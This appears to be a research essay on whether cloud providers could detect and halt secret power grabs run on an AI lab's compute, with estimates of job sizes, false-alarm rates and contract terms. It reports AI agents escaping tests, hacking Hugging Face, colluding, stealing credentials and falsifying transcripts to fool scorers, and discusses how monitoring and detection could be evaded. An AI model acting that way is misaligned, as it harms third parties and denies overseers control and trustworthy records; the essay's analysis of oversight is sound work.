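A compute owner can often tell roughly how large a job is and whether it is training or inference. This helps reveal a secret project only if the project differs from the lab's normal work in size or type. Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, so it would be hard to miss. But running thousands of copies of a model, or retraining an existing one, is routine work for labs and can take less than 1% of a large lab's machines.

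The examples below assume a lab with 500,000 accelerators (chips built for AI calculations), each about as fast as an Nvidia H100. This is on the low side for a frontier lab. The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put all five labs it covers above that level at the end of 2025.

### Three projects of different sizes

Suppose that insiders ran 10,000 copies of a finished model to plan a political campaign or look for weaknesses in computer systems. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the share of the fleet they need depends on how fast each copy writes and how many tokens an accelerator can produce:

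share of fleet = (copies × tokens per second per copy) ÷ (accelerators in the fleet × tokens per second per accelerator)

If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and an accelerator produces 1,000 a second across all the copies it is running, the project needs 500 accelerators, or 0.1% of the fleet. Both speeds are assumptions, and real ones vary a great deal with the model and the task. If each accelerator produced only 100 tokens a second with a larger model, the project would need 5,000 accelerators, or 1% of the fleet.

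The answer is much less certain under the range of estimates for the human brain that Forethought uses. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. If each copy needs 10^15 operations per second, in the middle of the range, 10,000 copies would need about 5,000 accelerators. They would need about 50 at the bottom of the range and the whole fleet at the top.

Ten thousand copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as about 49,000 full-time American workers. Epoch AI uses about $2 an hour as the typical price of renting an H100, so renting 500 would cost around $9 million a year. Today's models can't replace 49,000 experts, but if later ones could, a very small part of the fleet could do the work of that many people.

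Insiders who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would have to retrain a model. Nobody knows how much training that would take, but suppose they used 1,000 accelerators for a week, or 0.2% of that week's capacity. If each accelerator did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's top speed, the job would total about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. That is between 0.5% and 2.4% of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, its main model of 2024. Epoch AI assumed that turning GPT-4o into models that reason step by step took between 1% and 30% as much computing as the original training, so a week on 1,000 accelerators is a plausible size for a modest retraining job.

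A new frontier model is a different matter. At the same speed, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take 100,000 accelerators about 145 days:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 100,000) = 12.5 million seconds

This is similar to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

| Project | Accelerators | Duration | Share of a fleet of 500,000 | Share of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 | Rent at $2 an hour |
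|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running 10,000 copies | 500 | A year | 0.1% | 0.04% | $9 million |
| Retraining a model | 1,000 | A week | 0.2% | 0.08% | $340,000 |
| Training a new frontier model | 100,000 | 145 days | 20% | 8% | $700 million |

A secret project that stayed the same size would use a smaller share of a lab's computing power as the lab's fleet grew. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so the project's share would fall to about a quarter of its former level in a year. A run on 100,000 H100s would have used about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, but less than 6% a year later. The project might also need more computing power over time, for example if the people it targeted were defending themselves with better AI, but its needs might not grow as fast as the fleet.

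### What labs already run for themselves

Labs run large internal jobs as well as serving customers, so a secret project would be harder to spot than if nearly all their machines served customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and serving users. In 2024, research and development had the larger share, at about $5 billion against roughly $2 billion for inference. The 2024 figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last few months of the year.

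Anthropic uses even more of its compute internally. Tom's Hardware estimated from the company's prospectus that at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. A year earlier, the share for paying customers was as high as 44%. If the example fleet followed either lab's pattern, between 250,000 and 330,000 accelerators would be doing internal work at any time.

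Most of this work never becomes a product that an outsider could match to it. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. A compute owner could not treat an unexplained training job as suspicious just because no new model followed, since most training jobs end without one.

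Running thousands of copies of a model internally is normal too. Soni reported in the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The 10,000 copies in the example would add a third to that number. At the speeds assumed above, all 30,000 agents would need only 1,500 accelerators, and probably fewer, because agents spend some of their time waiting for other software.

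This kind of internal use has grown quickly. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means that the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and they measure how its research is done, not how much computing it uses. But they make it hard to argue that thousands of agents working inside a lab should alarm a compute owner.

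### A hundred false alerts a year

Suppose a compute owner had a program that could pick out illicit projects from its measurements. The lab runs 10,000 large jobs a year, and one of them is part of a plot. The program has a 95% chance of flagging the illicit job and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent one.

- Innocent jobs flagged: 9,999 × 1% = about 100
- Illicit jobs flagged: 1 × 95% = 0.95 on average
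- Chance that a given alert is real: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100) = about 0.9%

More than 99% of the alerts would be false, even though the program judges 99% of jobs correctly. This is because innocent jobs far outnumber illicit ones. If a plot occurred only once in ten years, the chance that an alert was real would fall to about 0.1%.

The figure of 10,000 jobs is an assumption, but spending data suggest it is reasonable. OpenAI's 2024 research budget, excluding the final training runs, would have paid for about 13,000 jobs the size of the retraining example.

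The assumed accuracy is too high. Researchers designed their classifiers to recognise types of job, such as training, rather than to distinguish legitimate training jobs from illegitimate ones. It isn't clear that power and chip measurements contain the information needed to tell them apart.

A better program would help, but even one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about ten false alerts a year, and any given alert would have only a 9% chance of being real. For an alert to be as likely real as false, the program could wrongly flag only about one innocent job in 10,000.

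A hundred false alerts a year is about two a week, which a small team could investigate if it had a way to settle each one. If the team checked the flagged jobs with a second test that was just as accurate as the first but used different evidence, about one false alert a year would remain, and the chance that a remaining alert was real would rise to about 47%. But different evidence is hard to find. Checking the same power readings again would tend to repeat the same mistake, and the team couldn't rely on the lab's own explanation if the lab's leaders were behind the job.

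Anthropic handles far more alerts than this. It checks its internal agents in two ways, according to Mint. One monitor examines every action on the main platform before the agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second monitor looks for problems afterwards and flags one or two cases in every thousand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). It sends around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person.

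Anthropic can narrow 100,000 alerts to 50 because its software can read what the agents wrote and did. A cloud company that knew only the machines' load and network traffic would have nothing comparable to read. The numbers give a sense of how much checking a lab needs to do when it runs tens of thousands of agents, but not of how accurate Anthropic's monitors are, since a low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss things.

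### Why the lab's own records reveal more

Two jobs can use the same number of chips for the same length of time and have different aims. A team could spend a week retraining a model to be more polite, or to favour the chief executive. The chip owner's electricity and network readings might be almost identical for both jobs, because the difference is in the training examples.

An investigator can't tell from a training job's size whether someone is planting a secret loyalty, even when the job is plainly unusual. Forethought notes that researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Safety researchers do this to learn how to detect such models, and their training jobs could closely resemble those of someone planting a secret loyalty. To tell them apart, the investigator would need to know who asked for the model, who else knew about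 it and where it went afterwards.

A lab has much of this information. Besides the scheduler's records, it keeps the code, the training data and the instructions that staff gave to the agents. Anthropic has shown that it can sort its computing by purpose, at least roughly. Soni reported that during a week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, as did 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI. When a job served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability. Amazon or Google could not have produced these figures from the machines they rent to Anthropic, because separating safety research from other research requires knowing what each job is for.

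Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads also drew on internal work records, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat service. Such records could be very useful to an investigator. A job labelled "evaluation" that no colleague has discussed is more suspicious than one colleagues have discussed for months, though a confidential project might also leave few messages.

These records are most useful against a junior employee, since leaders can decide who reads them. Anthropic's system for monitoring agents is meant to catch immediate threats and harmful behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Monitoring is also less useful against leaders, because a monitor that looks mainly for agents departing from their instructions might not flag agents that faithfully follow an executive's bad ones. The people a compute owner would most need to check therefore control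 the best evidence of a project's purpose.

### Plots that need more machines

The argument so far assumes that a plot could be small, but many of the scenarios that worry Forethought are large. Forethought describes a single person with access to millions of superintelligent systems, and AI workforces that put more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. At the speeds assumed earlier, a million copies would need 50,000 accelerators, or 10% of the example fleet. Five million would need 250,000, all that the lab would have left after serving its customers if it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2025.

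People inside the lab would probably be the first to notice such a large diversion. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so losing a tenth of its machines would delay research or force it to turn away business, and staff would want to know why. The compute owner might notice less, because it would see the same machines working about as hard as before, perhaps with a different pattern of traffic between them.

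Training a new frontier model would be visible to both, because 100,000 chips would have to work on one job for months. Organisations without access to the machines can also learn something about runs of this size. Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4.5 partly on satellite images of the Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, where it thinks the training took place. But Epoch AI already knew that the model existed, and a satellite image can show how many chips a building might hold without showing what they are doing.

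False alarms matter much less at this scale. If each run takes a fifth of the fleet for 145 days, the whole fleet has room for no more than about twelve a year. The owner could ask the lab to explain every one, rather than rely on a program to pick out the suspicious ones, and compare the answers with what the lab told its board, its investors and the government. This wouldn't work for retraining jobs, because the fleet has room for about 26,000 of those a year.

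Insiders might also want to develop better models than their colleagues have, which would take more than a few agents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company in 2027 will use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. In those proportions, a secret research programme with 10,000 agents would need between 3,250 and 6,000 accelerators, around 1% of the example fleet. A programme of that size would be easier to find than the agents alone, but far smaller than the lab's official research effort. To overtake that effort, the insiders would need much more compute or much better ideas.

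How well a project's size works as a warning therefore depends on what the plotters still need. If they need to design and test new weapons quickly, or get far ahead of their own lab, they probably need a large part of the fleet. But insiders with exclusive access already have the lab's best model, and some plans might require only a few thousand copies of it. Breaking into a military's autonomous weapons, for example, might depend more on how skilled the AI systems are than on how many there are. As models improve, each copy can do more, so the smallest dangerous project may become harder to see.

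## Have compute owners noticed misuse by large customers before?

No insider power grab is on record. The closest case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test and attacked another company. Other cases involve an AI agent at Alibaba, an Israeli intelligence unit and a social network. The Alibaba case is the only one in which a cloud company's own monitoring uncovered hidden misuse, and a firewall detected it from suspicious outgoing traffic, not from anything about the job itself.

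### How OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came to light

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems and copied private code and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the test from the internet.

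Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

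These agents resemble a rogue employee more than a plotting chief executive. They ran on machines that OpenAI had assigned to the test, and nobody in charge wanted them to attack anyone. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI described several warnings along the way:

- **26 May:** Around this date, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
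- **27 June:** A security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After agents overloaded an internal software store, staff found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests two days later.
- **19 July:** A security tool detected unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days.

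Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had detected the break-in earlier that week. Its software uses AI to sort security alerts, and several alerts together had pointed to an intruder. Hugging Face removed the intruder, reported the attack to law enforcement and worked out that AI agents were behind it, but didn't know whose they were.

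OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating the alert from the day before, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords and asked the company to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of the passwords because of the attack. This was nine days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw an agent breaking the rules.

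### Did a compute owner notice?

OpenAI doesn't say that any compute owner noticed the attack, or that it informed one. It names outside firms that helped with the response, including Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike, and JFrog, which makes the software store. A compute owner might still have raised a question privately, and OpenAI would have had little reason to publish that.

At least one hyperscaler could probably have seen something. Willison quotes a talk in which OpenAI said its agents had gained access to Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store passwords and keys. But the agents were using valid credentials that they had stolen or forged. When they changed settings in OpenAI's cloud account on 19 July, the changes would probably have looked to Microsoft or any other supplier like instructions from OpenAI's administrators.

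The agents' use of computing power would not have stood out either. At the speeds assumed earlier for running copies of a model, the 1,200 agents needed about 60 accelerators, or one in every 29,000 that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if each agent had needed a hundred times as much computing power, together they would have used only about 0.3% of OpenAI's accelerators. OpenAI had also ordered this test, so the owner of the computing power had no unexplained job to find.

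The alert on 27 June is the strongest reason in the record to doubt that a compute owner would have done better. OpenAI's staff had an accurate warning and knew which test it came from, but they let the test continue. Hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the activity had an innocent explanation. If a cloud company had called that day to ask about the scanning, OpenAI could have honestly said that it was running a security test.

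Inside the lab, the staff who investigated on 27 June knew that agents were using the software store as a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't appreciate this in early July. An outside company's warning would have had to reach someone who could connect it with what other teams knew.

OpenAI now uses software that reads the agents' written reasoning, and says it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI is judging the software against an attack it has already studied. A compute owner normally has no access to such reasoning.

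But an owner could keep records that a customer's agents cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. The agents did this to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own monitors used. However, on 19 July agents obtained passwords for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If a more capable group of agents erased a lab's logs, the owner's separate records of network traffic and account activity could help investigators reconstruct what had happened.

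OpenAI was slow to stop the model even after it knew what had happened. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family. On 29 July it found another version still in use. OpenAI had the scheduler records and knew which models to look for, advantages a cloud company would not have had.

### What the other companies' clouds missed

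The agents also misused computers that other people were renting. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and later used it to help attack Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer confirmed on 28 July that an OpenAI agent had hacked a customer's assets. A day earlier, Hugging Face had published a technical account that mentioned a system on another provider's infrastructure.

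Modal may have known earlier. It told OpenAI that the attack hadn't compromised its platform or the barriers between its customers, which suggests a limit on what such providers look for. A cloud company has strong reasons to detect one customer breaking into another's systems, but less reason to examine what happens inside a single customer's application, where the agents operated.

Outsiders have continued to find activity that both OpenAI and its suppliers apparently missed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity, and it told Hugging Face about the rest after he reported it. According to the same article, OpenAI acknowledged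 some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It has been searching about 50 petabytes of data to find these cases. The number of organisations suggests that most incidents caused too little visible damage for the people affected to identify the source, although some of them may have noticed and said nothing.

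In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, an opinion piece, attributed the break-ins to a miscommunication that gave the models internet access. A compute owner watching for attempts to get around network restrictions would have found little, because the connection was already open.

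### The firewall at Alibaba

Alibaba provides the best evidence that a cloud company can notice a problem before its customer does. *Let It Flow*, a 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers about training an AI agent called ROME, describes an early-morning alert from Alibaba Cloud. The cloud's firewall, which checks traffic entering and leaving a network, had flagged a burst of rule violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach private systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

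The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside hacker. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with the agent running code and using other software. Nobody had asked it to do these things. The agent had also diverted some of the accelerators from training to mining.

The firewall detected activity that the team's training measurements had not revealed, but it could show only that a server was sending forbidden traffic. Someone had to check records that the researchers held to learn that the agent was responsible. If the agent had used the accelerators for a secret task that needed no outside connection, the firewall would not have detected it.

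Alibaba owned both the cloud and the research team, so neither had much reason to hide the problem from the other. The warning also went straight to the people running the training, which helps only if they are not the ones planning a power grab.

### Microsoft, Amazon and customers who broke the rules

Human customers have misused cloud services too, and the best-known example involves Microsoft. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. The system had been running since 2022. In May 2025, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

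Microsoft opened a new review after the article appeared, and its president, Brad Smith, credited the reporting with prompting it. On 25 September he announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He also wrote that Microsoft had relied on its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and had not looked at the customer's content.

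So once journalists had told Microsoft where to look, it could confirm important parts of the story from records it already had, without reading any recordings. The Guardian's sources included leaked Microsoft documents and people who worked at the company, and some Microsoft engineers had reportedly worked with the unit on the system's security. A few employees' knowledge of the system had not led the company to act. The system became public after about three years, and Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks later.

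This case is encouraging in that it shows investigators sometimes need only ordinary evidence, such as how much storage a customer uses and emails about what the storage is for. A lab that asked its supplier for help with an unusual project might leave similar evidence, but insiders who already controlled thousands of rented machines would not need to ask for help.

Amazon didn't need to detect misuse by Parler, a social network it hosted that was popular with supporters of Donald Trump, because anyone with an account could read what users posted. Amazon said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence over several weeks. After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon told Parler that it wasn't removing such posts effectively, and stopped hosting it on the night of 10 January.

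The Parler case shows that a large cloud company can act quickly when the evidence is public and it is under strong pressure. But Parler was a much smaller customer than a frontier lab. The case is also not evidence that Amazon could have detected a secret use of its servers, because the offending material was public.

### Who noticed first?

| Case | Who raised the alarm | What they noticed | What the compute owner did |
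|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Hugging Face for the attack; OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs | An intruder in Hugging Face's systems | No known action by the owners of OpenAI's machines |
| Alibaba's ROME agent, 2025 | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Forbidden network traffic | Alerted the research team |
| Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | Journalists | Leaked documents and sources' accounts | Disabled some services seven weeks later |
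| Parler, 2021 | Amazon and members of the public | Posts on the site | Sent warnings for weeks, then suspended the site |

In all four cases, the evidence of misuse came from network traffic, a victim's systems, leaks or public posts. No owner discovered the misuse by measuring how hard the machines were working or by identifying a suspicious type of job. This fits how hard it is to infer a job's purpose from its size, but four cases can't show how often owners miss misuse.

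The sample is also biased. Attacks on other companies and leaks to newspapers tend to become public, while a cloud company that quietly questions a customer and resolves the matter has little reason to announce it. Owners may therefore have a better record than these cases suggest, or a worse one, since unnoticed misuse never gets reported. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at major AI developers. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, which would help show how each one came to light.

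The record of the Hugging Face attack also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI handled its investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The dates of OpenAI's internal alerts therefore come mainly from OpenAI itself. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

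Human plotters would probably be harder to catch than these agents. The agents left thousands of messages in a shared system, wrote down their reasons and attacked a company with its own security team. People who feared exposure would try to avoid all three. They might still need to steal passwords or break into outside systems, and a victim could then notice, as Hugging Face did. But they could use only the lab's rented machines to plan a political campaign or retrain a model to favour one person. That would trigger no firewall alert, and there might be no victim to report it until the plotters used what they had made.

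## What can a compute owner do to stop a lab?

Suppose Amazon suspects that someone at a lab is misusing the machines it rents out. Amazon's staff control the buildings, the cables and usually the system software, so they could shut the machines down within minutes. But the contract may forbid this or require notice first. And because the lab controls the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, Amazon could rarely stop the suspicious job without stopping other work too.

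The table lists a compute owner's options, roughly from mildest to most forceful. Reporting to others comes last, but the owner could do it at any stage. The legal basis for the options comes from the standard terms that AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud and Microsoft offer to ordinary customers. The speeds are estimates, except for notice periods.

| Measure | Speed | Legal basis in standard terms | Main side effects |
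|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Days | AWS can request information to check compliance | Alerts plotters who handle the reply |
| Demand an audit | Weeks or months | Weak without the lab's consent | Exposes research secrets |
| Refuse new capacity | A year or more | An owner need not sign new contracts | Slows all the lab's work |
| Throttle (slow the machines) | Minutes | Microsoft can do this for excessive use; otherwise a partial suspension | The lab chooses which jobs suffer |
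| Suspend the account | Immediately, or after 24 hours | Security risk, illegal use or serious breach | Cuts off the lab's users |
| Cut the network or power | Minutes | Same as for suspension | Same, and a power cut destroys evidence in memory |
| Tell the lab's board | Hours | Probably no obstacle | May warn a director who is in on the plot |
| Tell the authorities | Hours to report, longer to get a court order | Confidentiality duties limit what the owner can share | May expose an innocent lab's secrets |

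### What the standard terms allow

Under its terms, last updated in June 2026, AWS can suspend any part of a customer's service as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, could make AWS liable or could be fraudulent. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, even without its approval, so one employee's hacking could justify suspending a whole lab. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if a government asks. If AWS suspended a lab over a suspicion that turned out to be wrong, the lab couldn't claim lost profits, and the terms cap most other damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

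Google Cloud's terms from April 2026 set out a slower procedure. Google asks the customer to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy and can suspend the service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. But it can act immediately to protect its systems or other customers, to comply with the law, or if the customer has broken a restriction on a separate list. That list includes a ban on violating the acceptable-use policy, so Google could arguably skip the 24 hours for any breach of the policy. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Google widened its grounds for suspension again in September.

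Microsoft commits to suspending a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to giving reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. A limited suspension would suit a case where most of a lab's work was innocent.

Some plots would break cloud providers' rules more clearly than others. Microsoft bans illegal use and attempts to break into other people's systems, and a 2025 version of Google Cloud's policy banned promoting illegal activity or serious violence. A secret hacking campaign would violate both policies. Using AI to plan a political campaign might violate neither. Retraining a lab's own model to favour its chief executive might also be allowed, unless it broke a law, such as one against fraud.

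### What outsiders know about the labs' contracts

Frontier labs negotiate their own deals, which can replace these terms. Under Google's standard agreement, for example, a customer's order form takes precedence where the two conflict.

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the main public source on such deals. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable except for serious, uncorrected breaches, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which relays a report by Data Center Dynamics. Amazon therefore probably can't use its standard 30-day exit against Anthropic, but it may still be able to suspend service, since a contract can allow suspension without allowing cancellation. Press reports on the prospectus cover price, length and cancellation, but not suspension, audits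 or confidentiality. US securities rules also let companies redact parts of the contracts they file that aren't material to investors and that the company keeps private.

Even less is public about SpaceX's side of its deal with Anthropic. In May, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that this condition wasn't in the press release and might not be in the contract. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

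SpaceX never filed the agreements. When staff at the US securities regulator asked about this, SpaceX cited either side's right to leave on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Neither side can give notice until the initial periods end, so the earliest possible exits are in April 2027 for one agreement and between late May and late June for the other, depending on dates that neither company has filed.

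A right to end the lease without giving a reason could help a suspicious owner, who wouldn't have to prove misuse. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* observed that SpaceX might want the chips for its own models, which would also give it an innocent explanation for leaving. But the plotters would still have at least three more months of computing.

### Questions, audits and new orders

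An owner can start by asking the lab what a job is for. An earlier version of AWS's service terms required customers to provide information that AWS reasonably requested to check whether they were complying. A lab that refused would arguably be in breach, which could justify a suspension. But lab leaders who were plotting a power grab would probably give a plausible answer.

An audit could test the answer by comparing the lab's scheduler records with the chip-hours on its bills. The AWS clause requires customers to give AWS information but doesn't clearly let it search their systems. Labs would also resist showing their research to a competitor. Anthropic has already warned investors that its cloud suppliers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. An independent auditor would ease this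 worry, but the lab's leaders could spend weeks arguing about whom to appoint.

The owner could also refuse to sell the lab more capacity, which requires no accusation. This would take a long time to harm the lab, because the owner would still have to deliver what it had already promised and revenue can depend on capacity bought much earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic linked its 2026 revenue to capacity it had bought 12–18 months before. The lab might also take the refusal for commercial rivalry instead of a warning. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relayed reports that Anthropic was already struggling to get enough capacity because AWS, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor.

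### Can the owner stop a single job?

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider acting as an enforcer could restrict a single job as well as a whole customer. Their example is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Restricting a single job is difficult on machines whose scheduler the lab controls.

The owner could throttle the lab by withdrawing some of its machines, but the lab's scheduler would then decide which jobs run on the rest. In the earlier example of a lab with 500,000 accelerators, running 10,000 copies of a model took only 500 accelerators. The owner could withdraw 99% of the fleet and still leave ten times as many as the plot needed. Whoever controlled the scheduler could keep the secret project running and cut the computing power of customers and other researchers instead.

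The owner could try to use network traffic to identify the machines running the suspicious job and switch off only those machines. Losing a few chips would interrupt a whole training job. But machines fail often in large data centers, so labs save their progress regularly and restart interrupted jobs on other machines. The lab's software could handle the owner's shutdown the same way.

Cloud companies can suspend part of an account. Google customers group their machines and data into "projects", and under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google can suspend one project, which stops all the work in it, without suspending the customer's whole billing account. For customers who buy through resellers, Google Cloud also describes a milder suspension that blocks new virtual machines but lets existing ones continue. These tools would work well if the insiders ran their plot in a separate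 project. The insiders would have a better chance of avoiding suspension if they hid it among legitimate jobs, especially at a lab that runs all its work on one shared pool of machines.

To stop only the secret job, the owner normally needs help from someone at the lab with access to the scheduler. If a rogue employee is responsible, a phone call to the lab might be enough. If the chief executive is responsible, the owner would have to find an engineer willing to cancel the job or a director able to order the cancellation.

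### Cutting off innocent users

If nobody at the lab will help, the owner can suspend the whole account or disconnect the site. Cutting the outside network before the power would stop AI agents from attacking other companies' systems and keep the machines' memory intact for investigators, though a training job inside the site might carry on. Cutting the power would stop everything but erase whatever the machines hadn't saved.

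Either step would also cut off people who had nothing to do with the plot. A lab's models serve businesses, hospitals and government departments as well as millions of individuals. A hospital that used a model to summarise patient records could lose it mid-shift because Amazon suspected an executive at the lab. The owner couldn't easily spare the machines serving the hospital, because the lab decides which machines serve customers and can change this at any time.

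Microsoft's terms require customers to design their systems so that an outage doesn't put people in unacceptable danger, and customers who rely on its services in life-threatening situations do so at their own risk. These terms may protect Microsoft from a lawsuit, but they don't protect a hospital's patients during an outage. The hospital may also have bought the service from the lab or a software company and never agreed to Microsoft's terms.

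The owner would also be cutting off some of its own customers. Hindustan Times reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An owner could protect some of these customers by leaving on the machines where it hosts the lab's models itself, since it controls the software there. People using the lab's own app would still lose access. The owner could give users a few days' warning so they could move to another service, but the plotters could use that time to move too.

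### Telling the board or the authorities

A compute owner can report a suspicion without shutting down the machines, and the report may reach someone who can stop the right job. The lab's directors are the easiest people to tell. The customer is the company, so showing its directors information about its own account probably wouldn't breach confidentiality. Google sends formal notices to an email address the customer chooses. The plotters might control that address, but Google could write to the directors separately.

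Going to the authorities is harder. AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to a government or anyone else unless the law or a binding order requires it. Google similarly promises to share confidential information only with its own staff, affiliates and advisers, or when legal process requires it. So neither company could send a lab's files to a prosecutor just because it was worried. AWS might have more freedom to share power readings or the number of machines in use, since these don't reveal what is in the files.

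ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension and Termination Without Notice* describes AWS's acceptable-use policy as allowing AWS to report violations to law enforcement. But AWS's customer agreement overrides its policies where they conflict, so the policy probably doesn't let AWS volunteer a customer's content. AWS could report its suspicion and wait for an order to hand over the content.

The lab might hear about that order. AWS has to tell a customer about a legal demand for the customer's content unless doing so would break the law or the order, so investigators would want an order that required secrecy. Google can skip the warning if giving it might obstruct a government investigation or lead to someone's death or serious injury.

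### Notice periods and spare copies

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days. Google's 24-hour correction period would have taken about a third of that time, and a 30-day notice period would have been ten times as long as the attack. Faster AI systems would make such delays worse. By Forethought's arithmetic, a copy thinking ten times as fast as a person could do more than seven years' work in SpaceX's 90 days.

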